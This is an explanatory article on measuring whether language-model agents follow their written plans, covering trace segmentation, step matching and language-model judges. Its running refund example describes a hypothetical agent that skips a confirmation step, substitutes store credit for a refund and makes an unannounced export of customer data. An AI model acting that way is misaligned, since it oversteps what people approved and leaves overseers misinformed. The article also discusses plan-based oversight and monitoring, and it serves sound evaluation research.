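# Measuring whether AI agents do what their plans say: aligning written plans with execution traces

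## Plans, execution traces and what it means for them to agree

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools and using the results to choose its next action. The tools are ordinary software, such as a search engine, a file editor, a shop's order database or an email service. To use one, the model outputs a request, known as a tool call, with the tool's name and arguments (which customer, which file, what amount). The program around the model runs the request and logs it. The execution trace is the ordered log of all the tool calls in a task, with their results. Some papers, including *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025), call this a "trajectory".

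Many agents also write a plan, usually a short list of steps in plain prose. A finished task then leaves two records, the plan of intended actions and the trace of actual ones. Plan-to-action fidelity is the degree to which the actions in the trace match the steps of the plan. It is easy to judge when the plan has three steps and the trace has three calls. It gets harder because plans are written in prose while traces list function names, one planned step can take ten calls, and most agents have no mechanism that forces the two records to match.

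### What a plan does inside an agent

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the most common design for an agent, a loop of the same name. At each step, the model uses its context, meaning everything it has received and produced so far, to pick an action from a set A of things it can do in its environment. *ReAct* enlarged that set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. An element of L is called a "thought". A thought changes nothing in the environment and brings back no observation. It only joins the context, where it may influence later choices.

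Plans in ReAct are thoughts of this kind. The model may first write that it needs to search for x, then find y, then find z, and it may revise that list after a search returns nothing. ReAct treats the plan like any other text in the context, and the loop continues even if the next action is unrelated to the plan.

Other designs separate planning from acting. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as planner and another as executor. Given the request to follow the top contributor of a GitHub project, the planner writes two steps: go to the Contributors section, then identify and follow the top contributor. The executor turns the first step into a click on a particular link. In the simplest version, the planner never revises its plan. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) describes a web agent of this type, whose planner receives the goal and a screenshot of the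 opening page. The executor then has up to 30 actions to finish the task with that plan in its prompt.

A plan written at the start can use only what the planner knows then, so it cannot contain the contributor's name. If a search returns nothing, the executor may continue with steps that no longer fit. Erdogan and colleagues therefore have the planner write a new plan after every executor step, so that the name appears in the plan once the page has loaded. *Plover* (2026), a system for agents that operate graphical interfaces, splits the plan into completed steps, which stay fixed as history, and pending steps, which can change. When agents revise their plans like this, evaluators have to decide which version to compare with the trace.

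An executor that is given a plan may not follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tests this by comparing three conditions with the same model and the same available actions. In the first, the agent runs a ReAct loop with no explicit plan. In the second, the agent writes a plan, and the same ReAct loop receives it as context. In the third, the type of plan selects a dedicated executor program whose control flow follows the plan's structure. Measuring fidelity reveals the most about the model in the second condition, because when code fixes the order of the steps, as in the third, a good score for order mostly reflects the code.

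### Declared and instructed plans

A declared plan is one that the agent itself wrote, before or during the task. An instructed plan is one that a developer or user gave it, usually in the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives ahead of any request. (A planner and an executor that work as a pair count here as one agent, so the planner's output is a declared plan.)

Instructed plans are standard in programming agents. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studies SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair bugs in real code repositories. SWE-agent's system prompt contains the same four-phase plan for every bug, however trivial: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The paper calls such a plan "advisory and without enforcement".

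An agent that departs from an instructed plan has failed to follow an instruction, perhaps because its training instilled another routine. If it departs from a declared plan, it has wrongly predicted its own behaviour, and anyone who relied on that prediction was misinformed. The agent also chose the wording of the declared plan, so it could have made the steps so vague that almost any action would satisfy them, which it cannot do with the fixed wording of an instructed plan.

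Some plans contain both lines declared by the agent and lines instructed by the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lets the user open a proposed plan in a text editor and change it before work begins, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. A careful comparison would keep track of which lines came from the agent and which from the user.

### The refund example

Suppose that a customer writes to an online shop to complain about a double charge, and that the shop's support agent declares this plan:

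- P1: look up the customer's orders
- P2: check that a charge was made twice
- P3: ask the customer to confirm
- P4: refund the duplicate charge
- P5: email a confirmation

The execution trace then contains seven tool calls:

- a1: get_orders
- a2: get_charges (first order)
- a3: get_charges (second order)
- a4: export_customer_record
- a5: issue_store_credit
- a6: send_email
- a7: close_ticket

When compared by eye, the two records partly agree. The agent carried out P1 with a1 and P5 with a6. It carried out P2 with two calls because it had to fetch the charges for each order before comparing them.

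P3 is a skipped step because nothing in the trace corresponds to it. The agent never asked the customer to confirm anything. P4 is a substituted step, meaning that the agent pursued the step's purpose by another action. The plan named a refund, but the agent gave the customer store credit. A hasty reader might treat the two as equivalent, though they probably aren't to a customer who wanted the money back.

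The two remaining calls, a4 and a7, correspond to no plan step, so both are unannounced steps. Exporting the customer's record matters more than closing the ticket, because a privacy officer would want to hear about the export, while most people would expect a support case to end with the ticket being closed. Both are counted equally as unannounced steps unless somebody adds a judgement about the stakes.

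### Quality, success and reasons

An agent can have perfect fidelity to a bad plan. Suppose a support agent has a worse plan, which is to look up the orders, refund the most recent charge and email a confirmation. The trace matches the plan perfectly, but a customer whom the shop had charged correctly now has both the goods and the money. The fault is in the plan, and only a judgement of plan quality, meaning how well the plan suits the goal and the situation, would find it. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, score plan quality and plan adherence separately for this reason.

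Liu and colleagues deleted either the reproduction phase or the validation phase from SWE-agent's plan and found that an incomplete plan hurt performance more than having no plan. Part of that result comes from tool-use errors that have little to do with the plan's merits. Without the reproduction phase, DeepSeek-R1, one of the four models they tested, produced malformed tool calls in 349 runs.

A good plan does not guarantee success either. Oota and colleagues had a language model grade plans from 0 to 3 on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. DeepSeek-V4's plans averaged 2.84 both when a dedicated executor worked through them one step at a time and when they were only placed in the context of a ReAct loop, but the success rates were 64% and 48% respectively. The grades were also a poor guide to whether individual tasks would succeed. Their correlation with the outcome never rose above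 0.181 for any combination of model and planning method, and was sometimes slightly negative. Plan quality may still matter, because averages so near the top of the scale leave little variation for a correlation to pick up.

An agent can complete a task without following its plan, or fail while following it. If the support agent skips P3 but still refunds the right charge, the task succeeds even though the agent dropped a safeguard. Liu and colleagues manually examined bugs that an agent fixed without a plan after failing to fix them with the standard one. The standard plan included writing a test that reproduces the bug. The agent wrote an incorrect test and repeatedly patched the code against it. Without a plan, it skipped the test and produced a correct patch. Each of the four models had between 11 and 34 such bugs, but only 4 to 16 per model remained after a check for random variation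 between runs. Liu and colleagues also warn that when a fix comes so easily, the model may have seen the solution in its training data.

On average, runs that followed the standard plan more closely were more likely to fix the bug, but this did not hold for every model. Successful runs scored significantly higher on compliance for Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032). They also scored higher for DeepSeek-V3, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.60). For GPT-5 mini, failed runs were slightly more compliant, though this could also be due to chance (p = 0.285). Liu and colleagues attribute the GPT-5 mini result to bug difficulty, because the model often skips the reproduction phase on easy bugs but follows the plan on hard ones, which it is more likely to fail to fix. A compliance score used to predict that model's success would therefore partly reflect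 how hard the bug was.

Agreement between plan and trace can also be confused with faithful reasoning, which concerns whether the text a model writes reflects what produced its actions. Yao and colleagues said that one advantage of ReAct is that people can inspect the reasoning to understand the basis of the model's decisions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) casts doubt on that. It attributes ReAct's performance to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the task, rather than to the interleaving of reasoning with action or the content of the reasoning. This evidence is indirect and comes from models that are now old. It concerns what drives success over many tasks and does not establish the cause of any single action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more cautious point that the ReAct loop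 is a pattern of interaction, which does not by itself establish that the written reasoning explains the computation behind an action.

In the refund case, the gap would appear if the agent announced that it would check for a double charge, made both get_charges calls, and then issued a refund it would have issued whatever the calls returned. The plan and trace would agree on every line, yet the check would have played no part in the decision. To discover that, somebody would have to rerun the task with different charges in the database and see whether the refund still went out. Fidelity is a more modest property, but we can check it by reading the plan and the trace. For example, we can establish that the agent never asked the customer without looking inside the model.

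### Approving or auditing an agent by its plan

People increasingly supervise agents by reading plans. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the code and writes a plan. It cannot edit the source until the user approves, unless the user has enabled the option to bypass permissions in that session. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a training lesson, recommends that engineers start in plan mode and correct the plan before any code exists. It argues that under the older way of working, reviewers see nothing until the change is finished, when rework is slow. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a similar arrangement for a data-platform agent.

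Anthropic lets users approve a plan and have the agent continue in "auto mode", without routine requests for permission. The plan may then be the last thing they read before the work is done. A second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that go beyond the user's request, touch unfamiliar infrastructure or appear to stem from hostile content. These tests are sensible, but they don't check whether an action was in the plan. *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025) inspected the implementation and found that the plan is a text file with no further structure, which the agent reads back and starts working from.

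Approval is useful only if the plan is good and the agent follows it. A shop manager who approved P1 to P5 agreed to a refund that would be issued after the customer confirmed. The manager did not agree to store credit and never had the chance to object to the export.

Readers are not especially good at judging the plan, either. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with agents on six everyday tasks, including flight bookings and credit card payments, in a simulated environment. Taking part in the planning and execution helped people repair imperfect plans and fix errors, but it did not align their trust with the agent's actual performance. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled them. A fidelity score would not have helped with that, because it takes the plan as given. It addresses the approver's other problem, which is whether the agent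 followed the plan.

An auditor who arrives after the run has the trace, but it may be long. Liu and colleagues report 179 transitions from one action to the next per run for Devstral-small. An auditor who treats the plan as a summary of the trace is assuming high fidelity. Comparing the two shows the auditor where to look first, which in the refund case is a4. This requires a plan that the auditor can find. Jia and colleagues found no explicit plan in two of the three sets of traces they examined, one from a programming agent and one from a commercial data agent, and did not score plan adherence for either.

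## Dividing plans and traces into comparable steps

To compare a plan with a trace, an evaluator must find the plan and then divide both records into steps. The choices made at this stage, before any steps are matched, can change the result.

### Finding the plan

Jia and colleagues prompt a language model to act as a judge, comparing a plan with a trace and returning a score. They instruct the judge to look first for sections of the trace labeled PLAN, treating the earliest as the initial plan and any later ones as revisions. If there are none, the judge should infer a plan from the agent's "thinking" text or from a to-do list. If it finds no plan there either, it must write "I cannot find a plan." It must not fill gaps in the plan with steps the agent carried out.

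Without that last rule, the comparison would be circular. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), for example, includes a prompt that has a model read a finished trace and write a first-person account of how the agent planned to solve the problem, with an ordered list of the tools it used. This is a reasonable way to summarise a run, but a plan built from the trace will match the trace whatever the agent originally intended. In the refund example, such a plan would probably include "export the customer's record", so the agent would seem to have announced the most worrying call in advance.

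Plans inferred from thinking text have a milder form of the same problem. A ReAct agent often writes a thought just before each call, such as "now I need the charges for the second order". A plan assembled from these thoughts is almost guaranteed to match the trace, because each thought describes the call the agent is about to make. It seems safer to accept a passage as a plan only if it covers several actions that the agent had not yet taken when it wrote the passage.

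*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that agents log their plans as structured data, which would make extracting the steps unnecessary. Each plan has a version number and a list of intended steps, and each executed step records the version it belongs to. In one example, an agent investigating a database fault plans to check name resolution, the listeners (programs that accept connections), the network and recent changes. The second check finds a listener down, so the agent logs a second version of the plan with a pointer to that finding. An evaluator with only the first version would probably report the last two checks as skipped, although the agent had recorded their replacement in the second.

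### Runs without a plan

DeepEval, a library for evaluating language-model applications, also extracts plans from the agent's reasoning. According to the documentation for its *Plan Adherence* metric, a run passes with the maximum score of 1 if its trace neither states nor implies a plan, because there was nothing to adhere to.

Jia and colleagues require their judge to state when it finds no plan, but their prompt still requires a score from 0 to 3 and doesn't specify which to give in that case. They avoided the problem in their own study by running the judge only on traces with visible plans. Oota and colleagues instruct their judge to give 0 when it can identify no completed plan step. Read literally, this covers a run with no plan at all. They also use a rule-based program to check whether agents carry out steps in order, and for that program they exclude runs with nothing to score and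 report them separately.

Suppose that an agent works on 100 tasks, writes a plan in 60 of them and averages 0.60 for adherence on those 60. A later version writes a plan in only 20 tasks but follows its plans exactly as well as before. The averages come out as follows:

| Convention for a missing plan | Plans in 60 of 100 runs | Plans in 20 of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 1 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
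| Score of 0 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Excluded and reported | 0.60, from 60 runs | 0.60, from 20 runs |

Under DeepEval's convention, the agent appears to improve when it plans less. It would also appear to improve if a logging fault lost its reasoning, and DeepEval warns that an unexpected perfect score usually means the reasoning is missing from the trace.

Scoring a run without a plan as 0 treats failing to write a plan as failing to follow one. That might be defensible if the agent's instructions required a plan, but a separate count of missing plans would still be more informative. Excluding these runs seems the best of these conventions, provided the number excluded appears next to the average. The remaining runs may not be typical, since an agent might plan only when a task looks hard.

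### Cutting the plan into steps

The lines of a plan do not reliably correspond to its steps. Oota and colleagues give a plan from the household game ALFWorld for moving two pillows to a sofa. It has six lines, and each joins two clauses with "and", as in "Go to that location and take the pillow." An agent that goes to the location but does not take the pillow has completed half of that line. Splitting the plan at each "and" gives twelve units and lets the evaluator record which half is missing.

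Two of those twelve units tell the agent to identify where a pillow is. The agent may well do this, but it needs no tool call to do so, so nothing in the trace would directly confirm or refute it. Oota and colleagues remove text that names no action, such as explanation or encouragement, and treat units without an executable action as unscorable. Coverage, the share of plan steps that the agent carried out, should exclude unscorable steps from both the numerator and the denominator. Counting them as skipped would penalise the agent for work that leaves no record, and counting them as done would let an agent raise its score by adding lines like "consider the options carefully".

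P2 in the refund plan, "check that a charge was made twice", can be only partly scored, because the agent must fetch the charges and then compare the amounts, and only the fetching leaves a tool call. An evaluator can split P2 and score the first half, or keep it whole and accept the fetching as evidence for both. The second option would give full credit even to an agent that fetched the charges and never compared them.

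Nested plans require another choice. One ALFWorld plan has two goals, to acquire a peppershaker and to place it in a drawer. Beneath them are five actions: go to the countertop, take the peppershaker, go to the drawer, open it and put the peppershaker inside. Oota and colleagues score the lowest level, which names things that a trace can confirm. But an agent that found the peppershaker on a shelf would miss one of the five actions, going to the countertop, while achieving both goals. An evaluator can reasonably use either level but shouldn't count both, because the same work would then earn credit twice. (The choice also changes the score.)

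Some plans list alternatives. For a task that involves heating a tomato and throwing it away, one plan gives seven actions in case the tomato is in the fridge and six in case it is on the countertop. Counting every action as a step would give thirteen steps, although the agent never meant to carry out all of them. Oota and colleagues say that their measure of order does not apply to such plans.

### Cutting the trace into units

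The simplest unit in a trace is the single call, but even single calls need some standardising because the same action can take different forms. *VIGIL* (2026), a system for enforcing rules on agents' behaviour, gives the example of reading a file, which an agent might do through the shell, with a dedicated tool or as part of a larger request. *VIGIL* converts all of these to the same type of event before it checks anything.

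Many plan steps take several calls, so evaluators often want units larger than a single call. Process mining, which reconstructs business procedures from software logs, has long had a version of this problem called event abstraction, or turning low-level events into recognisable activities. *Event Abstraction for Process Mining using Supervised Learning Techniques* (2016) explains that the logs often served another purpose, so their events can be too fine-grained for analysis. Software can cluster the events without training data, but then somebody has to name the clusters. If people have already labelled the activities in some traces, a model can learn to label the rest. An expert can also write down the pattern of low-level events that each activity should produce, an approach that *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) builds on.

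*Combining Abstract Argumentation and Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes the type of activity an event belongs to from the particular occurrence of that activity. In the refund trace, a2 and a3 clearly belong to the same type of activity, fetching charges, but whether they are one occurrence or two is a separate decision. One common simple rule merges consecutive events of the same type, which gives one occurrence, and the other counts every event separately, which gives two.

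Tool names are often too general to show what kind of work an agent is doing. Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPProf*, examined three runs of a task to deploy a Git server. Of the 105 authentication operations, 102 were labelled only "run", as were 97 unrelated operations. Zheng and colleagues therefore have a language model read the whole trace, mark each point where the agent switches to a different piece of work, and give each piece a short name, such as "diagnose authentication". The model then divides those pieces further where it can.

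They compared the result with 2,948 stages that people had marked in 405 traces of programming agents. Their measure, B³ F1, checks how closely the model and the human annotators agree on which other operations belong in the same group as each operation. A score of 1 would mean identical groups. The model scored 0.764, against 0.541 for grouping by action type. It scored only 0.480 for placing its cuts exactly where the annotators did. Most of the errors came from cutting too finely, which is the better way to err because it is easier to join two pieces of one activity later than to notice that a single piece contains two activities.

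The same instruction did badly on a set of computer-use traces, where it produced coarser segments and scored 0.448. Small changes in wording can also change how coarse the segments are. *HISR* (2026) prompts for many short segments, with at least four where possible. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) treats everything the agent does in response to a user's message as one segment. The refund trace could therefore have seven units, four or more, or one.

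Phase labels record the role of an action but not its content. *Skill Transfer* (2026) uses six: setup, execute, validate, recover, output and other. Liu and colleagues use phases specific to programming agents, such as navigation and patching. A refund and a store credit would presumably both fall under "execute", so an evaluator with only the labels could not see that the agent had substituted one for the other. *Skill Transfer* avoids this by giving each step a more specific free-text tag and copying the relevant tool calls into the record word for word. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026) also keeps the detail available, by recording four linked levels, from single operations up to the goal of the task.

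Zheng and colleagues assume that each task occupies an unbroken stretch of the trace, but people often switch between tasks at a computer, and an agent handling several requests might too. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*, group events into activities that begin when somebody adopts a local objective and end when they achieve it, abandon it or move on to another. They then assign each activity to a task, even if other work separates it from the rest of that task. To test this, they cut up recordings of two to fifteen tasks and shuffled the pieces together. Their method scored 0.974 at recovering the original tasks, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Real multitasking may be harder to separate, though, because the tasks in the test came from unrelated recordings.

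An evaluator could also have the agent mark the boundaries as it works. Wei (2026), in *Trajectories That Segment Themselves*, had programming agents declare each new hypothesis about the cause of a bug, and treated everything up to the next declaration as one phase. The declarations made up 9.8% of the text that the agents wrote. An annotator who could not see them placed 24 of 40 boundaries correctly, compared with 11.5 for random placement, so later readers can recover some but not all of this structure. The method doesn't work on existing logs, because the agent has to make its declarations during the run. It also lets the agent influence the units used to evaluate it, which is a bigger problem when measuring fidelity than when producing training data, as Wei was doing.

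### Scripts, retries and sub-agents

One tool call can do several things. A programming agent might send a single shell command that runs the tests, deletes a folder and uploads the result. *HyperTool* (2026) bundles actions by design, letting a model pack a predictable chain of tool calls into one block of code. If a command or block lists its actions openly, the evaluator can split it into one unit per action. A script with loops and conditions is harder to split because its text doesn't show which branches ran, but records from the operating system help. Zheng and colleagues used such records to capture 1,520 program launches and file operations and link each to the task that caused it.

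Retries create the opposite problem, because the agent makes several calls for one intended action. In the pillow example, the agent's trace contains "put pillow 1 on sofa 1" followed by "move pillow 1 to sofa 1", presumably because the game did not accept the first wording. Oota and colleagues tell their judge not to penalize retries unless they replace or prevent a planned step. How retries are counted can greatly affect results. In 440 runs of web agents, Zheng and colleagues found that agents spent 44.6% of their steps trying to recover from problems in failed runs and 12.0% in successful ones. If every retry counts as a separate unit, an agent on a website where actions often fail will seem to take many actions that it never planned.

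Grouping retries into one unit makes sense, but the evaluator should keep the failed attempts. The segmentation prompt in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) requires the segments to cover every action exactly once, in the original order, including mistakes, loops and actions with no effect. The evaluator should also keep each call's result with the call. A refund call that returned an error shows that the agent attempted P4, but the customer did not receive the refund.

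Some agents delegate work to others, known as sub-agents. In one set of traces examined by Jia and colleagues, a manager agent writes a plan and hands parts of it to a search agent. The search agent writes its own plan, makes up to four tool calls and then plans again. Their judge lists problems separately for each agent. In the profiler that Zheng and colleagues built, a sub-agent's operations inherit the task label of the agent that launched it. An evaluator can combine these ideas by treating all the delegated work as one unit when checking the manager's plan, and comparing the individual calls with the sub-agent's own plan. Merging everything into one list would make dozens of searches look unplanned, because the manager's plan would not mention them.

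### Gaps in the log

A single log entry can show that an agent carried out a step, but showing that it skipped one requires a complete log, at least for the kind of action the step involves. *VIGIL* makes a closed-world assumption, which means it treats anything absent from the log as not having happened. This is safe only if the agent cannot act without being logged.

The verdict on P3 in the refund plan, "ask the customer to confirm", depends on whether the log covers every way the agent can contact the customer. If the agent can use only send_email, the trace shows that it did not ask before issuing the store credit, because its only email came afterward. If it can also type into a chat window that the log does not cover, it may have asked and received an answer, so P3 should be marked "unknown". *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes a recording system for programming agents that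 logs interaction with the user alongside file edits and shell commands. Such a log would show whether the agent asked.

Some links, such as which request caused a particular file change, are uncertain even when the log is complete. Zheng and colleagues leave ambiguous links unassigned so that guesses are not mistaken for evidence.

Evaluators can also create gaps by filtering the trace. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) counts only tool calls with lasting side effects as actions. This suits its aim of finding which workflow steps depend on others so that the workflow can run more efficiently. In the refund trace, this filter would remove a1, a2 and a3, which only read data, so the agent would seem to have skipped P1 and P2.

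### Two ways to cut the refund trace

If each call is its own unit, the refund trace has seven units. If a2 and a3 form one unit, "fetch the customer's charges", it has six. The agent's actions are the same either way, and a4 and a7 are the only calls without a counterpart in the plan. But those two calls make up 29% of the units in the first version and 33% in the second.

The difference grows if the evaluator can pair each plan step with only one unit. With seven units, P2 pairs with a2 and a3 is left unpaired, so three of the seven units (43%) look unannounced. With six units, P2 pairs with the combined unit and the share remains 33%. The seven-unit division would therefore penalise an agent for looking up two orders one at a time.

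Someone who already knows the plan could also divide the trace to fit it. They could group calls a1 to a4 into one unit called "gather account information" and easily match it to P1 or P2. The export of the customer's record would then count as part of a step that the manager approved, and closing the ticket would be the only remaining action that the plan didn't mention.

For this reason, evaluators should finalize the segmentation before anyone looks for matches. Whoever divides the trace, whether a person or a model, should not see the plan, and vice versa. Zheng and colleagues took a similar precaution by segmenting all 405 traces before loading the human annotations. If a rule works badly, the evaluator should change it and reapply it to every trace, because adjusting individual traces would bring back the same bias.

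## Deciding whether an action carries out a planned step

After dividing the plan into steps and the trace into tool calls, the evaluator must decide which calls carry out which steps. In the refund example, get_orders plainly carries out P1, "look up the customer's orders". It is less clear whether issue_store_credit carries out P4, "refund the duplicate charge". Evaluators who disagree about this will give the same agent different scores.

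### Possible relations between steps and calls

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, offer a set of labels that can be used to decide whether an action carries out a planned step, though they designed the labels to compare a human plan with a model's plan for the same task. Their percentages therefore describe planning, rather than how closely an agent's execution trace follows its plan.

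The researchers used 104 tasks on live websites, for which experts had already marked the essential intermediate goals. A language model turned those goals into short plans, and the researchers corrected the wording by hand. GPT-5 nano then compared each plan based on the experts' goals with one that a model had written.

The judge labels each step of the human plan according to how many steps in the model's plan correspond to it. The human step is missing if none do and decomposed if several do. If exactly one does, the match is perfect when the two steps have the same intent, and partial when the model's step captures only some of the human step's intent, as "select an item" does for "select the first item". A model step is matched if it corresponds to at least one human step, and unmatched otherwise.

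When the model planned in ordinary prose, 60.6% of the human steps had a perfect match, 5.7% had a partial match, 29.5% were decomposed and 4.2% were missing. In the other direction, 29.4% of the model's steps had no match in the human plans, a large difference that the 4.2% figure does not reflect. Comparing a plan with a trace also requires both directions, because looking for each planned step in the trace finds skipped steps but misses unannounced ones, which are found by looking for each step of the trace in the plan.

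An evaluator can use the labels to measure fidelity by replacing the human steps with plan steps and the model's steps with tool calls. Decomposition then becomes common, since many planned steps take more than one call. The scheme also needs a label for a call that carries out several steps at once. Aghzal and colleagues have no such label, so if one model step covered two human steps, both could count as perfect matches. A refund tool that automatically emails the customer would carry out both P4 and P5, and an evaluator who let each call match only one step would report the other as skipped.

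| Relation | Refund example |
|---|---|
| Exact match | P1 with a1 |
| Partial match | P4 with a refund of half the duplicate charge (hypothetical) |
| One step, several calls | P2 with a2 and a3 |
| Several steps, one call | P4 and P5 with a refund tool that also emails the customer (hypothetical) |
| No match | P3, which has no call, and a4 and a7, which have no step |

The substituted step, P4 with a5, does not fit comfortably in any of these rows.

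### Wrong arguments, failed calls and other routes

If the shop's agent calls issue_refund as planned but passes the number of another customer's charge, the customer who complained receives nothing. Calling this a partial match seems too generous, because a partial match should mean that some of the intended effect occurred. A sensible rule is that an exact match requires the right tool and the right value for every argument the plan step specifies. If P4 had specified only "issue a refund", the evaluator could not use the plan to call the argument wrong, and would have to treat the mistake as bad execution of a step that the agent did follow.

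Jia and colleagues divide this problem between two judges. Their Tool Calling judge checks the arguments of each call, even when the call follows the plan, while their Plan Adherence judge checks whether the agent did what it had planned. The division helps a developer find the fault. But anyone who reads only the adherence score might see a good mark for an agent that refunded the wrong person. (The adherence rubric does ask for correct completion of each step, so a strict judge might deduct for it anyway.)

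A call can also have the right tool and arguments and still return an error, so it is best to record attempts and completions separately. In the web tasks, 34.2% of the agent's actions left the page unchanged, so an evaluator who matched steps to actions by name alone might have credited many steps that had no effect. Oota and colleagues use both standards. Their program for checking order counts an action whether or not it succeeded, while their adherence judge checks for evidence of completion.

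The hardest cases are when the agent achieves the intended effect through a different action. For example, the shop's agent might cancel the duplicate charge before the payment goes through, so the customer keeps the money without a refund. An evaluator who compares actions would find no match for P4, while one who compares effects would find that the agent had achieved it.

To assess execution, Aghzal and colleagues compare effects. After the agent has worked on a planned step, a judge reads the current page and the action history, then answers yes or no to whether the step has had its intended effects. For plans written in PDDL, a formal planning language in which each action has stated preconditions and effects, the judge also receives the list of effects. Cancelling the duplicate charge would presumably pass this check, while store credit would fail if the judge took the intended effect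 to be the return of the money.

Checking effects alone can be too lenient about how the agent produced them. When the web agents were stuck, they often resorted to a Google search, which could lead them to take the information from a website other than the one in the task. A judge who checked only whether the agent had the information might accept that, but a person who had approved the use of one site might not. It is therefore worth recording, for every substituted step, both that the agent took another route and whether that route produced the intended effect.

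### Rules and text similarity

The simplest way to decide whether an action matches a step is to write a rule by hand. A rule for P4 might accept a call if it uses issue_refund with the duplicate's charge number. Oota and colleagues' order checker uses hand-written rules for each benchmark to compare the intent and target of a step with those of an action.

One of their ALFWorld plans shows how much such rules have to cover, even in a simple text game. The plan includes the steps "Go to sink" and "Put mug in coffeemachine", and the trace contains "go to sinkbasin 1" and "move mug 1 to coffeemachine 1". A person can easily see that these match, but a program needs rules specifying that a sinkbasin is a sink and that moving a mug to a coffee machine counts as putting it there. In the same trace, the agent visits countertop 1 and then countertop 2, where it finds the mug. Both visits fit the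 step "Go to countertop", so the rules also have to let one step match several visits during a search.

Rules give the same answer every time, need almost no compute, and let anyone see why an action matched a planned step. They usually err by missing valid matches that their author did not foresee. Jia and colleagues cite AgentRewardBench, a test of automatic evaluation for web agents, as evidence that rule-based methods underestimate how often agents succeed. That finding concerns whole tasks, but unforeseen matches would cause the same problem for single steps. ALFWorld has few verbs, so its rules can be fairly complete, but an agent with shell access can do the same thing in too many ways to list.

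Text similarity can match calls to plan steps without a list of synonyms. The evaluator writes each call as a phrase and measures how similar that phrase is to the plan step, either by counting shared words or by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The evaluator usually compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the evaluator accepts the call and the step as a match.

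Matching by shared words fails on the refund example. "Refund the duplicate charge" shares "charge" with get_charges, apart from the plural, and no word with issue_store_credit, so P4 would pair with a call that only read data. Embeddings would probably do better at finding a5, because refunds and store credit are related in meaning, but a high similarity score would hide the substitution of store credit for a refund. Embeddings are also not very sensitive to small but important details in a tool call. Most would represent "refund order 1041" and "refund order 1042" almost identically.

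Similarity is more useful where a general resemblance is enough. Jia and colleagues use cosine similarity to measure whether a judge gives similar written reasons each time it scores the same trace. For matching steps, similarity seems best suited to shortlisting likely calls, with a rule or a judge then deciding whether a call carries out the step.

### What a language-model judge returns

A language-model judge can read a plan step and a call as a person would, without a list of synonyms or a threshold. Evaluators still have to choose what the judge returns, which determines how much anyone can learn from the result.

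The most detailed option is a verdict on each step and the actions that correspond to it. The refund example has five steps and seven calls, so asking about each pair separately would take 35 questions. Aghzal and colleagues avoid this by giving the judge both lists together. For every human step, the judge returns a short explanation, the numbers of the corresponding model steps and one of the labels. It must also list every model step it could not match. A reviewer can dispute one line of the answer without rejecting the rest.

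A judge can instead return one verdict on the whole plan. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge the outcomes of plans written by an agent playing Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. They trained the agent to decide when to write a new plan. The agent completed 16% of its plans after training on example games and 20% after further training by trial and error. The share of plans it appropriately dropped in favour of a new one also rose, from 35% to 41%.

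Counting appropriate replanning separately makes sense, because in a game where a skeleton can attack at any moment, finishing every plan would be foolish. But if the two categories do not overlap, 39% of the better agent's plans were neither completed nor appropriately replanned, and a single verdict on each plan does not show whether the agent abandoned it at once or missed only its last step. The refund run would count as an incomplete plan, just like a run in which the agent did nothing.

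The third option, a score for the whole trace, lies between these. Jia and colleagues and Oota and colleagues both ask their judges for a whole number from 0 to 3, defined in a written rubric. Such scores are easy to average over many runs and distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. They do not show which step went wrong, so two agents could both score 2 when one did not send a courtesy email and the other did not ask for consent. Both rubrics therefore require the judge to write out its evidence before giving the score.

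### Agent GPA

The most extensive test of such judges is by Jia and colleagues. Their framework, Agent GPA (for goal, plan and action), is based on the idea that a judge with one narrow question will detect more than a judge with many. It has separate judges for goal fulfilment, plan quality, tool selection, plan adherence, tool calling, logical consistency and execution efficiency. Each judge's prompt combines a fixed definition of what it assesses with agent-specific material: a description of how the agent works, one or two examples of errors and a template for the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge in nearly all the experiments.

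The main test used TRAIL, a dataset of agent traces in which experts had marked the errors. Of its 148 traces, 117 come from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that call for web browsing and other tools. These are the traces in which a manager agent plans and delegates work to a search agent. Jia and colleagues used 58 of them to develop the prompts and kept the other 59, which contain 281 marked errors, for testing. People then read the judges' output and decided whether it identified each error and whether it cited where in the trace the error occurred.

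The Agent GPA judges together identified 267 of the 281 errors (95%) and located 241 (86%). A single judge given the general prompt supplied with TRAIL and a description of the agent identified 154 and located 138. Without the description, it identified 151 but located only 87, so the description helped it locate errors but barely increased the number it identified. The gap between the separate judges and the single judge was widest for errors that the experts had rated as low in impact, of which the separate judges caught 80.7% and the single judge at most 29.8%.

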